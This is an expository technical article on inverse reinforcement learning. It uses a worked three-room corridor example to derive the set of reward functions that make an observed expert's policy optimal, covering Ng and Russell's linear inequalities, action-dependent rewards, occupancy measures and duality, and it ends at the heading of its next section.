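# Inverse reinforcement learning as a search for rewards that make an expert optimal

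## What is given, what is sought, and where did the problem come from?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour which reward the agent is maximising. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies a reward (a number that scores each situation) and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car that has to merge into a congested freeway. Recordings of other drivers show when they braked and accelerated, but not how they weigh speed against safety, which a newcomer would need to know to predict them or to drive as they do. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the first methods for estimating this kind of reward in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They worked in a restricted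 setting where the observer knows exactly how the environment responds to actions and assumes that the observed agent, the expert, acts optimally.

### Markov decision processes

Inverse reinforcement learning models an agent's decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each state, $R(s)$, or to each state-action pair, $r(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step the agent must wait for it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for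 about 0.35 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

A corridor of three rooms, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in order, is small enough to work through by hand. The agent has two actions. "Right" moves it up one room and "left" moves it down one, except that "right" in room 3 and "left" in room 1 leave it where it is. The discount is 0.9. Suppose for now that the reward is 1 in room 3 and 0 in the other two, written (0, 0, 1), and that at every step the agent collects the reward of the room it is in.

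A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. "Always go right" is a policy. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows the rule from then on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

Nobody has to add up the infinite series to find it. Everything after the first term is just the value of the next state, discounted once, so for a policy that picks one action per state

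$$V^\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s')$$

This is the Bellman equation for the policy. In the corridor, an agent that always goes right stays in room 3 once it is there, so $V(3) = 1 + 0.9\,V(3)$, which gives $V(3) = 10$. Room 2 has no reward and leads to room 3, so its value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Room 1 leads to room 2, so its value is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$.

To judge a policy one also needs to know what a departure from it would bring. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum for an agent that takes action $a$ once in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

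$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of the action, meaning what the agent gains or loses by that one deviation. For "always go right" under the reward (0, 0, 1) the numbers are these:

| Room | Value $V$ | $Q$ of "right" | $Q$ of "left" | Advantage of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 | −0.81 |
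| 2 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 | −1.71 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher value from any state. Taken literally, that calls for a comparison with every other policy, and with 20 states and 4 actions there are about a trillion policies that pick one action per state. A second Bellman equation makes the comparison unnecessary. The best achievable value $V^*$ satisfies

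$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

and nothing else does. If there were two solutions, the largest gap between them could be no more than $\gamma$ times itself, and since $\gamma$ is below 1 the gap must be zero. So if a policy's own value function passes this test, the policy is optimal. Passing the test means that no single deviation, in any state, has a positive advantage. With 20 states and 4 actions that takes 60 comparisons. In the corridor it takes three, and since all three advantages of "left" are negative, "always go right" is optimal for (0, 0, 1).

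### The same model with the reward missing

An MDP without its reward is often written MDP\R. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the distribution of the starting state. The inverse problem adds an expert. In the corridor, the observer has the map, knows what both actions do and that the discount factor is 0.9, and sees the expert go right in every room. The three rewards in the rooms are unknown.

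Classical IRL assumes that the observer knows a lot in advance. Arora and Doshi list a completely observable state space, the action space and fully known transition probabilities as prior knowledge, and their formal definition adds that the observer sees the demonstrations perfectly. The expert therefore has no information about its own state that the observer lacks.

The discount is an odd thing to assume the observer knows. An observer could in principle measure the transition probabilities, since they are part of the world, but the discount describes the expert's patience, which is arguably as much a matter of taste as the reward. The discount also affects which rewards make the expert optimal. Suppose the reward is (1, 0, 2). An agent in room 1 can stay there and collect 1 forever, or cross the empty middle room and then collect 2 forever. At a discount of 0.9, staying is worth 10 and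 crossing is worth 17.2, so an optimal agent crosses. At a discount of 0.4, staying is worth about 1.67 and crossing about 1.53, so it stays. An observer who sees the expert go right from room 1 would therefore keep (1, 0, 2) as a candidate if the discount is 0.9 and reject it if the discount is 0.4.

The expert's behaviour can be given as a policy or as trajectories. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) describes three algorithms from Ng and Russell's paper. Two require the expert's whole policy, meaning the action it would take in every state. The other needs only trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, though it still requires the transition probabilities. Trajectories are the more realistic input. Arora and Doshi point out that nobody has a table of what a driver would do in every contingency, while datasets of real freeway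 traffic exist. But trajectories can miss states. In the corridor, an expert who starts in room 1 walks through all three rooms, so one recording reveals the entire policy. If the expert starts in room 3, it never leaves, and a recording of any length contains nothing about rooms 1 and 2.

The problem also assumes that the expert's policy is optimal for its own reward. This assumption turns behaviour into evidence about the reward. If the expert goes right in room 2, then going right there must be at least as good as going left under the expert's reward, and that restricts the unknown numbers. Without some such link between what an agent does and what it wants, no amount of observation would restrict them. Optimality is the strictest link available, and people seldom act optimally. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the expert is trying to optimise, "without necessarily succeeding".

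The output is a reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Many rewards usually qualify, including a reward of zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell first described the whole set of them, the feasible reward set, and then added rules for picking one. Arora and Doshi define the goal slightly differently, as the reward that "best explains" the behaviour. This allows for an expert who is not quite optimal, but it requires a score for how well a reward explains the behaviour, whereas the classical formulation only requires a test of whether the expert's policy is optimal under that reward.

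The name "inverse reinforcement learning" is slightly misleading. Reinforcement learning usually means learning by trial and error in an environment that the learner does not fully know. The classical inverse problem involves no trial and error. The observer has a complete model of the environment and reasons backwards from a finished policy to the rewards, so "inverse planning" would be a more accurate name.

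### Older versions of the question

Economists were inferring objectives from choices long before there was any reinforcement learning to invert. In 1938 Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference: if a consumer buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first over the second. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed when a finite record of purchases fits a utility function. Let $x_i$ be the bundle bought at prices $p_i$. The record fits a continuous, increasing and concave utility function exactly when there are utility levels $u_i$ and positive weights $\lambda_i$ such that, for every pair of purchases,

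$$u_i - u_j \le \lambda_j \, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j)$$

The prices and bundles are data, so these inequalities are linear in the unknowns, and a computer can check them quickly. Ng and Russell likewise turn each observed choice into a linear inequality that the unknown reward must satisfy.

Critics of revealed preference raised two objections that also apply to IRL. An observer who sees someone buy an orange rarely knows what else the buyer considered and turned down. The buyer's tastes may also change between purchases, in which case two purchases are not evidence about the same utility function. The classical formulation of IRL avoids both problems by assuming that the MDP includes every action available in each state and that the reward stays fixed while the observer is watching.

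The problem also arose in control engineering. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find all performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, and a performance index corresponds to a reward, usually with the sign reversed so that it counts as a loss. Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with a single control variable, a linear control law and quadratic losses. His main result is that a stable control law is optimal if and only if its return difference has an absolute value of at least one at all frequencies. In classical feedback theory, engineers used the return difference to measure how well feedback suppresses the effect of variations in the components.

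It follows that some stable control laws are optimal for no loss in Kalman's class. Afriat's theorem likewise rules out an increasing utility function for some shopping records. The requirement that utility be increasing is essential, since a function that rates all bundles equally would fit any record. In both settings, an observer can discover that the agent is not optimising anything of the assumed kind. An observer who follows Ng and Russell cannot, because their setting allows the zero reward, for which every policy is optimal. Some reward therefore always fits, and the whole difficulty is choosing among the rewards that do.

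Writers on IRL disagree about who deserves credit for the problem. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* credits Russell with first proposing the concept in 1998, whereas *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the first formulation to Kalman and credits Ng and Russell with bringing it into MDPs. Writers also disagree about how IRL relates to inverse optimal control. Arora and Doshi describe inverse optimal control as the recovery of a map from states to actions, which is hard to reconcile with Kalman's own statement of the problem, where that map is the input. The account by Adams and colleagues seems more accurate. They write that the fields began separately, with inverse optimal control more concerned with stability and continuous systems, but have since merged so far that the names are interchangeable.

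Operations research has a third version of the problem, called inverse optimisation. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, define it as taking decisions as input and determining an objective, or constraints, that make those decisions exactly or approximately optimal. Some of this work closely resembled IRL before IRL had a name. In 1992 Burton and Toint estimated the costs of the arcs in a network from the shortest paths through it. A shortest-path problem is a sequential decision problem with deterministic actions, much like the corridor. In 2001 Ahuja and Orlin showed that the inverse of a linear program can itself be a linear program, a year after Ng and Russell derived a linear program for finding the reward of an MDP.

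*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) characterises classical inverse optimization by its premise that the observed decisions are exactly optimal, which classical IRL also assumes. One difference is how the two fields choose among the objectives that fit. Operations researchers most often start from a prior estimate of the unknown parameters and take the nearest vector that makes the decision optimal. Ng and Russell had no prior estimate, so they needed another kind of rule. Chan and colleagues write that the fields developed in parallel with "limited cross-pollination", which is surprising given how much they share.

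### Why Russell and Ng wanted the reward

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the problem its present form. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed it in three pages and offered no algorithm. As Adams and colleagues relay his statement, the observer is given the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reached the agent, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. This is broader than the problem he and Ng solved two years later. Their version uses an MDP, in which the agent sees the full state, so the observer needs no separate record of what the agent sensed, and it considers a single environment instead of varying circumstances.

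Russell's motive was partly scientific. He thought IRL might provide computational models of human and animal behaviour, for which rewards are difficult to specify by hand. This aim reappears in the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system", and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and songbird vocalisation as examples. A biologist can film a bee's route between flowers but can only infer from it how the bee weighs nectar against flying time.

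The other motive was practical. In apprenticeship learning, a system learns a skill from someone who already has it, which helps when the reward is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the curb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng say that, although they can drive competently, they could not confidently supply the weights. In practice, they report, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating the task is much easier than specifying its reward. In the best-known early success, researchers recovered a reward over 24 features from an expert pilot's flying, and a remotely controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres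 from it.

An apprentice could also skip the reward and copy the policy directly, for instance by training a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. Ng and Russell seek the reward instead because they claim that the reward function, and not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Neither they nor anyone else had proved this claim, and Abbeel and Ng call it a presupposition on which the entire field of reinforcement learning is founded.

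As some support for the claim about succinctness, Abbeel and Ng cite work in biomechanics that explains complicated arm movements in primates with just one simple principle, that a limb moves so as to minimise jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes). In the corridor, the reward is no more succinct than the policy, since three rewards are no shorter than three actions, but it does transfer better. If somebody rewires the controls so that "right" moves the agent down the corridor and "left" moves it up, an apprentice who copied the policy walks to room 1 and stays there, collecting nothing. An apprentice who has the reward (0, 0, 1) and knows about the rewiring works out the new optimal policy and presses "left". This assumes that the apprentice has recovered the right reward and not merely one that fitted the old corridor.

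Experiments only partly support the claim. Adams and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared policies learned through a recovered reward with policies learned directly from the expert. When the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same, estimating the reward tended to add error, and direct imitation did better. When the reward was simple, or when the experimenters changed the dynamics after training, IRL clearly did better. In 2017 the same researchers found that IRL could outperform direct imitation even with complicated rewards if the learner had a good representation of the reward and of the transitions.

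## Which rewards make the expert's policy optimal?

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by describing exactly which rewards make the expert's policy optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, these are the rewards that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The proof uses little more than the Bellman equation for the expert's policy.

### From optimal actions to linear inequalities

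An expert usually takes different actions in different states, which would complicate the algebra. Ng and Russell therefore rename the actions separately in each state so that the expert's action is always called $a_1$. Renaming an action doesn't change where it leads. If an expert in the corridor went right in rooms 1 and 2 and left in room 3, $a_1$ would mean "right" in the first two rooms and "left" in the third. For the expert who always goes right, $a_1$ is "right" in every room, and the only other action is "left".

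For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the probabilities of the next state. In the corridor,

$$P_{\text{right}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{left}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $R$ be the column of unknown rewards and $V$ the column of the expert's values. The Bellman equation for the expert's policy becomes $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, and solving it for $V$ gives

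$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists for a discount below 1, since the series $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$ converges to it. The series also shows what the entries mean. The entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the discounted number of visits that an expert starting in $s$ can expect to make to $s'$. For the corridor the inverse is

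$$(I - 0.9\,P_{\text{right}})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 8.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

An expert who starts in room 1 spends one step there, then one step in room 2, which counts as 0.9 after discounting, and then stays in room 3 forever, which counts as 8.1. Multiplying the matrix by the reward (0, 0, 1) gives the values 8.1, 9 and 10 found earlier.

The inverse problem is tractable because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward. The best achievable value $V^*$ is not linear in the reward because it contains a maximum over actions.

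Optimality requires $a_1$ to be at least as good as every other action $a$ in every state $s$:

$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\, V(s') \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

The agent collects the reward of its current state whatever it does next, so $R(s)$ stands on both sides. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, drops this common term and the factor $\gamma$ to reach $P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V$, where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every component. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives the theorem, which The Gradient states in the same form. The policy that always takes $a_1$ is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

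$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\succeq\; 0$$

Everything to the left of $R$ is known, so these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Each state has one inequality for every action the expert did not choose there. With the 20 states and 4 actions from earlier, this gives 60 inequalities in 20 unknowns.

The theorem requires a discount factor above zero. At zero, the agent ignores future rewards, and its current reward under any state-only reward function is the same whatever action it takes, so every policy is optimal.

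### Why single deviations are enough

The inequalities cover only single deviations from the expert's policy, but another policy may differ from it at every step. They are still enough to show that the expert's policy is optimal, because the second Bellman equation has a unique solution. A more direct argument proves this too, and also shows when the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

Suppose that no single deviation has a positive advantage, and take any rival policy $\pi'$. An agent that follows $\pi'$ for one step and the expert's policy afterwards gets at most $V(s)$. If it follows $\pi'$ for a second step as well, it again cannot gain, wherever the first step has taken it. After $n$ such steps,

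$$V(s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[ R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R(s_{n-1}) + \gamma^n V(s_n) \right]$$

As $n$ grows, the last term shrinks to zero because $V$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. This leaves the value of $\pi'$ on the right, so $\pi'$ is no better than the expert's policy. HTW Dresden's *Bellman Equations and Optimal Policies* uses the same chain in the opposite direction to prove that switching to better actions improves a policy, and warns that going from finitely many steps to infinitely many needs care. That step is valid here because the last term goes to zero.

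If every inequality is strict, the expert's policy is the only optimal one, because any policy that takes a different action in some state loses value at that step and, by the argument just given, cannot make up the loss later. If one inequality is an equality, the agent can switch to the other action in that state without losing value, so there is a second optimal policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) builds on the strict version. Its reward is a sum of possibly infinitely many basis functions, and a series of matrix powers replaces the matrix inverse.

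A state-only reward cannot always make the expert's policy strictly optimal. If another action $a$ has the same next-state probabilities as the expert's action $a_1$ in some state, that state's row of $P_{a_1} - P_a$ is zero, and the two actions are equally good under every state-only reward.

### The set for the corridor

In the corridor the theorem's matrix is

$$(P_{\text{right}} - P_{\text{left}})(I - 0.9\,P_{\text{right}})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.1 & 0.9 \\ -1 & -0.9 & 1.9 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

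Each row is the difference between two sets of discounted visits to the three rooms. Going right from room 1 takes the expert to room 2, and its visits from then on are (0, 1, 9). Going left keeps it in room 1, and if it always goes right after that, its visits are (1, 0.9, 8.1). Subtracting these from (0, 1, 9) gives the first row, (−1, 0.1, 0.9). As a check, multiplying the three rows by the reward (0, 0, 1) gives 0.9, 1.9 and 1, and multiplying these by −0.9 gives the advantages of "left" in the earlier table.

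The row for room 2 is the sum of the other two, so it adds nothing. Two conditions remain:

$$R_3 \ge R_2, \qquad R_1 \le 0.1\,R_2 + 0.9\,R_3$$

If the first condition fails, the expert in room 3 would do better to step back into room 2 now and then. The second condition is easier to read after multiplying by ten: $10 R_1 \le R_2 + 9 R_3$. The left side is what an agent collects by staying in room 1 forever, and the right side is the value of starting in room 2 and going on to room 3. If this condition fails, an expert in room 1 would do better to stay there.

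For a general discount $\gamma$, the second condition is $R_1 \le (1-\gamma)R_2 + \gamma R_3$. For the earlier reward (1, 0, 2), the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.8 at a discount of 0.9 and 0.8 at a discount of 0.4, so this reward makes the expert's policy optimal at 0.9 but not at 0.4.

If the three rewards were independent draws from the same normal distribution, room 3 would have the highest reward in a third of the draws, and about 32 per cent of the draws would satisfy both conditions. Seeing what the expert does in every room therefore rules out about two thirds of the candidates and establishes little more than that room 3 has the highest reward. It does not show which of the other two rooms is better, since (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) both satisfy the conditions.

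### Why the set is a convex cone

Each inequality in the theorem has zero on its right-hand side, so it holds on one side of a plane through the origin. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex cone, so multiplying one of them by a positive number, or adding any two, gives another reward that satisfies all the inequalities.

Doubling all the rewards doubles the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged, so we can't infer the unit of reward from the expert's behaviour. If a policy is optimal for each of two reward functions, it is also optimal for their sum, because no other policy has a higher value under either one. In the corridor, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2) both make the expert's policy optimal, and so does their sum, (1, 0, 3).

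The converse fails. The reward (1, 0, 3) is also the sum of (0, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 0), and an agent with only the reward (1, 0, 0) would go left. A reward that fits the expert can therefore include a component that favours different behaviour but is too small to change what the expert does.

The corridor's cone is a wedge with two flat faces, one for each condition. Inside the wedge, "always go right" is the only optimal policy. On a face, another policy ties with it. Where $R_3 = R_2$, for example, an expert in room 3 loses nothing by stepping back into room 2. The faces meet along the line where all three rewards are equal, and there every policy is optimal. Because the faces are flat, a linear program can search a set like this for the reward that scores best on some further criterion.

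### Rewards that depend on the action

When the reward also depends on the action, a deviation changes the immediate reward, so the cancellation in the proof no longer works. For this case, *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) states that a reward $r(s,a)$ is feasible if and only if the advantage is zero for every action the expert takes with positive probability and at most zero for every other action.

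This is a way of checking a candidate someone already has. Metelli and colleagues also derive an explicit form, which generates all the feasible rewards directly:

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') - A(s,a)$$

Here $V$ is any function of the states. $A$ is nonnegative, and it can be positive only on actions that the expert never takes. It is the negated advantage, so it measures how much the agent would lose by taking an action.

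Every feasible reward has this form because the definition of the action value, $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$, can be solved for $r$. The loss is $A = V - Q$, so replacing $Q$ with $V - A$ gives the formula. Conversely, any permitted $V$ and $A$ give a reward that makes the expert optimal. On the expert's own actions $A$ is zero, so the formula reduces to the Bellman equation for the expert's policy. That equation has only one solution, so the chosen $V$ is the expert's value function. Every other action then has value $V - A$, which is at most $V$, so deviating from the expert's policy cannot increase the value.

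In the corridor, choosing $V$ = (8.1, 9, 10) and losses of 0.81, 1.71 and 0.9 for going left gives the familiar reward of 1 in room 3 and 0 elsewhere. Choosing zero for all of $V$ and a loss of 1 for going left in each room instead gives a reward of 0 for going right and −1 for going left in every room. An expert with this second reward dislikes going left but doesn't care which room it is in. Both rewards fit the behaviour equally well, and the observer can exclude the second only by deciding to consider state-only rewards.

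That decision takes the explicit form back to Ng and Russell's theorem. If the reward in a state is the same for $a$ as for $a_1$, equating the two expressions gives

$$A = \gamma\,(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,V$$

When rewards depend only on the state, the values determine the losses. Requiring those losses to be at least zero gives exactly the theorem's condition. In the corridor, an observer who allows rewards to depend on the action has six unknowns and can choose three values and three losses. With state-only rewards, the observer has three unknowns, and choosing the three values determines both the rewards and the losses.

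Metelli and colleagues point out that the loss term depends on the expert's policy but not on the environment, while the two terms with $V$ depend on the environment but not on the policy. The $V$ terms are an instance of potential shaping, which is one source of the ambiguity in the reward. The discount appears only once in the formula, and *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this to adapt the proof to a discount that may differ from the expert's. With the policy, transitions and discount fixed, each reward corresponds to exactly one $Q$ function, so every discount below 1 has its own feasible set.

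An expert that randomises reveals more about the reward than one that does not. If it takes two actions in the same state, both must have an advantage of zero, which turns an inequality into an equality. Suppose the expert in the corridor sometimes goes left in room 1. Under state-only rewards, $R_1$ must then equal $0.1 R_2 + 0.9 R_3$ exactly, and the wedge shrinks to one of its faces. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) observe in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constraints depend only on whether the expert ever takes an action, not on how often. One step to the left in a thousand therefore has the same effect as five hundred, though the single step looks much more like a mistake.

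Metelli and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the expert's policy is the only optimal one whenever every action it does not take has a strictly negative advantage. This is true if the expert picks one action per state, but not if it randomises between two equally good actions, because always taking the first of them is then optimal too.

If an observer knew that the expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes, they could infer that any action it never takes is strictly worse, which would exclude the faces of the wedge from the set of possible rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls this kind of policy "maximally supportive" and proves that it carries the same information about the reward as the set of all optimal policies. Ng and Russell assume only that the expert's action is among the best, which is safer if the expert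 may have settled ties by habit.

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the explicit form to problems that end after a fixed number of steps and have no discount. Values, losses and rewards may then differ from step to step:

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)$$

Their published formula has a misprinted plus sign before the sum. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli give it with the minus. The error is easy to see in the corridor with one move left. If an expert in room 2 goes right, room 3 should be at least as good as room 1. Under state-only rewards, the minus sign gives $R_3 \ge R_1$, while the plus sign gives the reverse.

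### Visits, flows and a certificate of optimality

We can also describe the same set in terms of where a policy takes the agent. The occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ of a policy is the expected discounted number of times the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, when the starting state is drawn from a given distribution $\nu_0$. If the expert in the corridor starts in room 2, its discounted count is 1 for going right in room 2, 9 for going right in room 3, and 0 for every other state and action.

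The total reward of a policy is the sum of $\mu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, which is linear in the visit counts $\mu$. The visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals.

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = \nu_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a)$$

Every nonnegative $\mu$ that satisfies these equations corresponds to some policy. Finding an optimal policy is therefore a linear program, in which we maximise a linear function over a polytope (a many-dimensional solid with flat sides).

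Every linear program has a dual, and here the dual has a simple interpretation. It looks for a function $v$ of the states that satisfies

$$v(s) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

for every state and action, and among such functions it minimises the average of $v$ over the starting states. By the same step-by-step argument as before, any such $v$ is a ceiling on what a policy can earn from each state. Strong duality means that the lowest ceiling equals the highest total reward. The expert is therefore optimal if and only if some ceiling touches the total that the expert collects. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this condition, a duality gap of zero, to define the feasible set for a single optimal expert. The function $v$ serves as a certificate: anyone who has it can confirm that the expert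 is optimal without solving the MDP.

The conservation law allows one to rewrite the gap as

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu_E(s,a) \left[ v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') - r(s,a) \right]$$

where $\mu_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. No bracket is negative, so the sum is zero only if the bracket is zero for every state-action pair that the expert visits. The bracket is the loss $A(s,a)$ of the explicit form. The two descriptions therefore agree, except that duality requires a zero loss only in situations the expert actually gets into.

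In geometric terms, the expert's occupancy measure is a point of the polytope, and a reward is a direction. The reward is feasible if no point of the polytope lies further in that direction, that is, if

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\bigl(\mu_E(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } \mu \text{ in the polytope}$$

The directions with this property form the normal cone at the point. An expert that picks one action per state sits at a corner, where the cone contains a wide range of directions. An expert that mixes actions sits on an edge or a face, where the cone is thinner. This thinning is the same collapse of the wedge. Kim and colleagues also fix the scale by considering only nonnegative rewards that add up to 1, so their feasible set is a slice through the normal cone.

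*Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) used duality to characterise the costs for which an expert is optimal. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) extends this characterisation to continuous states and actions. It proves that the set of such costs is still a closed convex cone and that its conditions reduce to Ng and Russell's linear programs when the expert always takes $a_1$. The expert's policy may even depend on the whole history, because the occupancy measure records only where the expert goes and what it does there.

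Their version also bounds how far the expert is from optimal when the conditions hold only approximately. If the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ and no ceiling inequality fails by more than $\varepsilon$, the expert is within $\varepsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal, which is $11\varepsilon$ at a discount of 0.9. Ng and Russell's inequalities, as they stand, show only whether a reward makes the expert's policy optimal.

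### Optimal everywhere, or only where the expert goes?

Ng and Russell require the expert's policy to be optimal from every state, while the duality form requires this only from the starting distribution. The two requirements are equivalent when the expert visits every state, but they can differ otherwise.

Suppose the expert starts in room 2 and goes right, so it never visits room 1, and consider the reward (0.95, 0, 1). Going right earns 9. The best alternative is to go left and stay in room 1 forever, which earns $0.9 \times 9.5 = 8.55$, so the expert is optimal. The function $v$ = (9.5, 9, 10) proves this because it satisfies all six ceiling inequalities and equals the expert's total in room 2. But the reward fails Ng and Russell's condition, because 0.95 exceeds 0.9. An agent placed in room 1 would earn 9.5 by staying and 9.05 by going right.

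The feasible set for state-only rewards depends on the starting room as follows:

| Expert starts in | Rooms it visits | Conditions on the reward | Largest $R_1$ if $R_2 = 0$ and $R_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1, 2, 3 | $R_3 \ge R_2$ and $R_1 \le 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$ | 0.9 |
| Room 2 | 2, 3 | $R_3 \ge R_2$ and $R_3 \ge R_1$ | 1 |
| Room 3 | 3 | $R_3 \ge R_2$ and $0.9R_1 + 0.1R_2 \le R_3$ | 1.11 |

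Even if the expert starts in room 3 and stays there, room 1 may have the highest reward in the corridor, as long as the extra reward is too small to make up for the walk.

Deleting Ng and Russell's inequalities for the unvisited rooms does not give the weaker requirement, because the remaining inequalities admit rewards for which the expert is not optimal. For an expert who starts in room 2, deleting the row for room 1 leaves $R_3 \ge R_2$ and $R_1 \le 1.9R_3 - 0.9R_2$, and the reward (1.5, 0, 1) satisfies both. But an agent with that reward should go left and stay in room 1, which earns 13.5 against the expert's 9. The row for room 2 does not exclude this reward because it compares the expert only with an agent who steps left once and then goes right. Checking single deviations is sufficient only if the check covers every state. The duality form avoids the problem because $v$ must be a ceiling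 in room 1 as well, so it accounts for the best the agent could do there.

The requirement also changes abruptly with the starting distribution. If the expert has a one-in-a-million chance of starting in room 1, its policy there matters. The reward (0.95, 0, 1) is then no longer feasible, because an expert with that reward would lose 0.45 millionths by going right, and exact optimality rules out any loss, however small.

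Recent theoretical papers differ in which requirement they use. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli define the feasible set by requiring a non-positive advantage in every state. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) require only that the expert's total reward from the starting distribution be as high as possible. They remark that earlier definitions were more restrictive because those definitions assume a policy for the expert in every state.

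Which requirement to use depends on what the observer has seen. If the observer knows the whole policy, the stricter requirement is better, because the expert's action in room 1 is evidence that excludes (0.95, 0, 1). If the observer has only recordings that begin in room 2, they don't show what the expert does in room 1. Guessing that it would go right there too, as it does everywhere else, could exclude the true reward.

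## Why does a reward of zero always qualify, and what else does?

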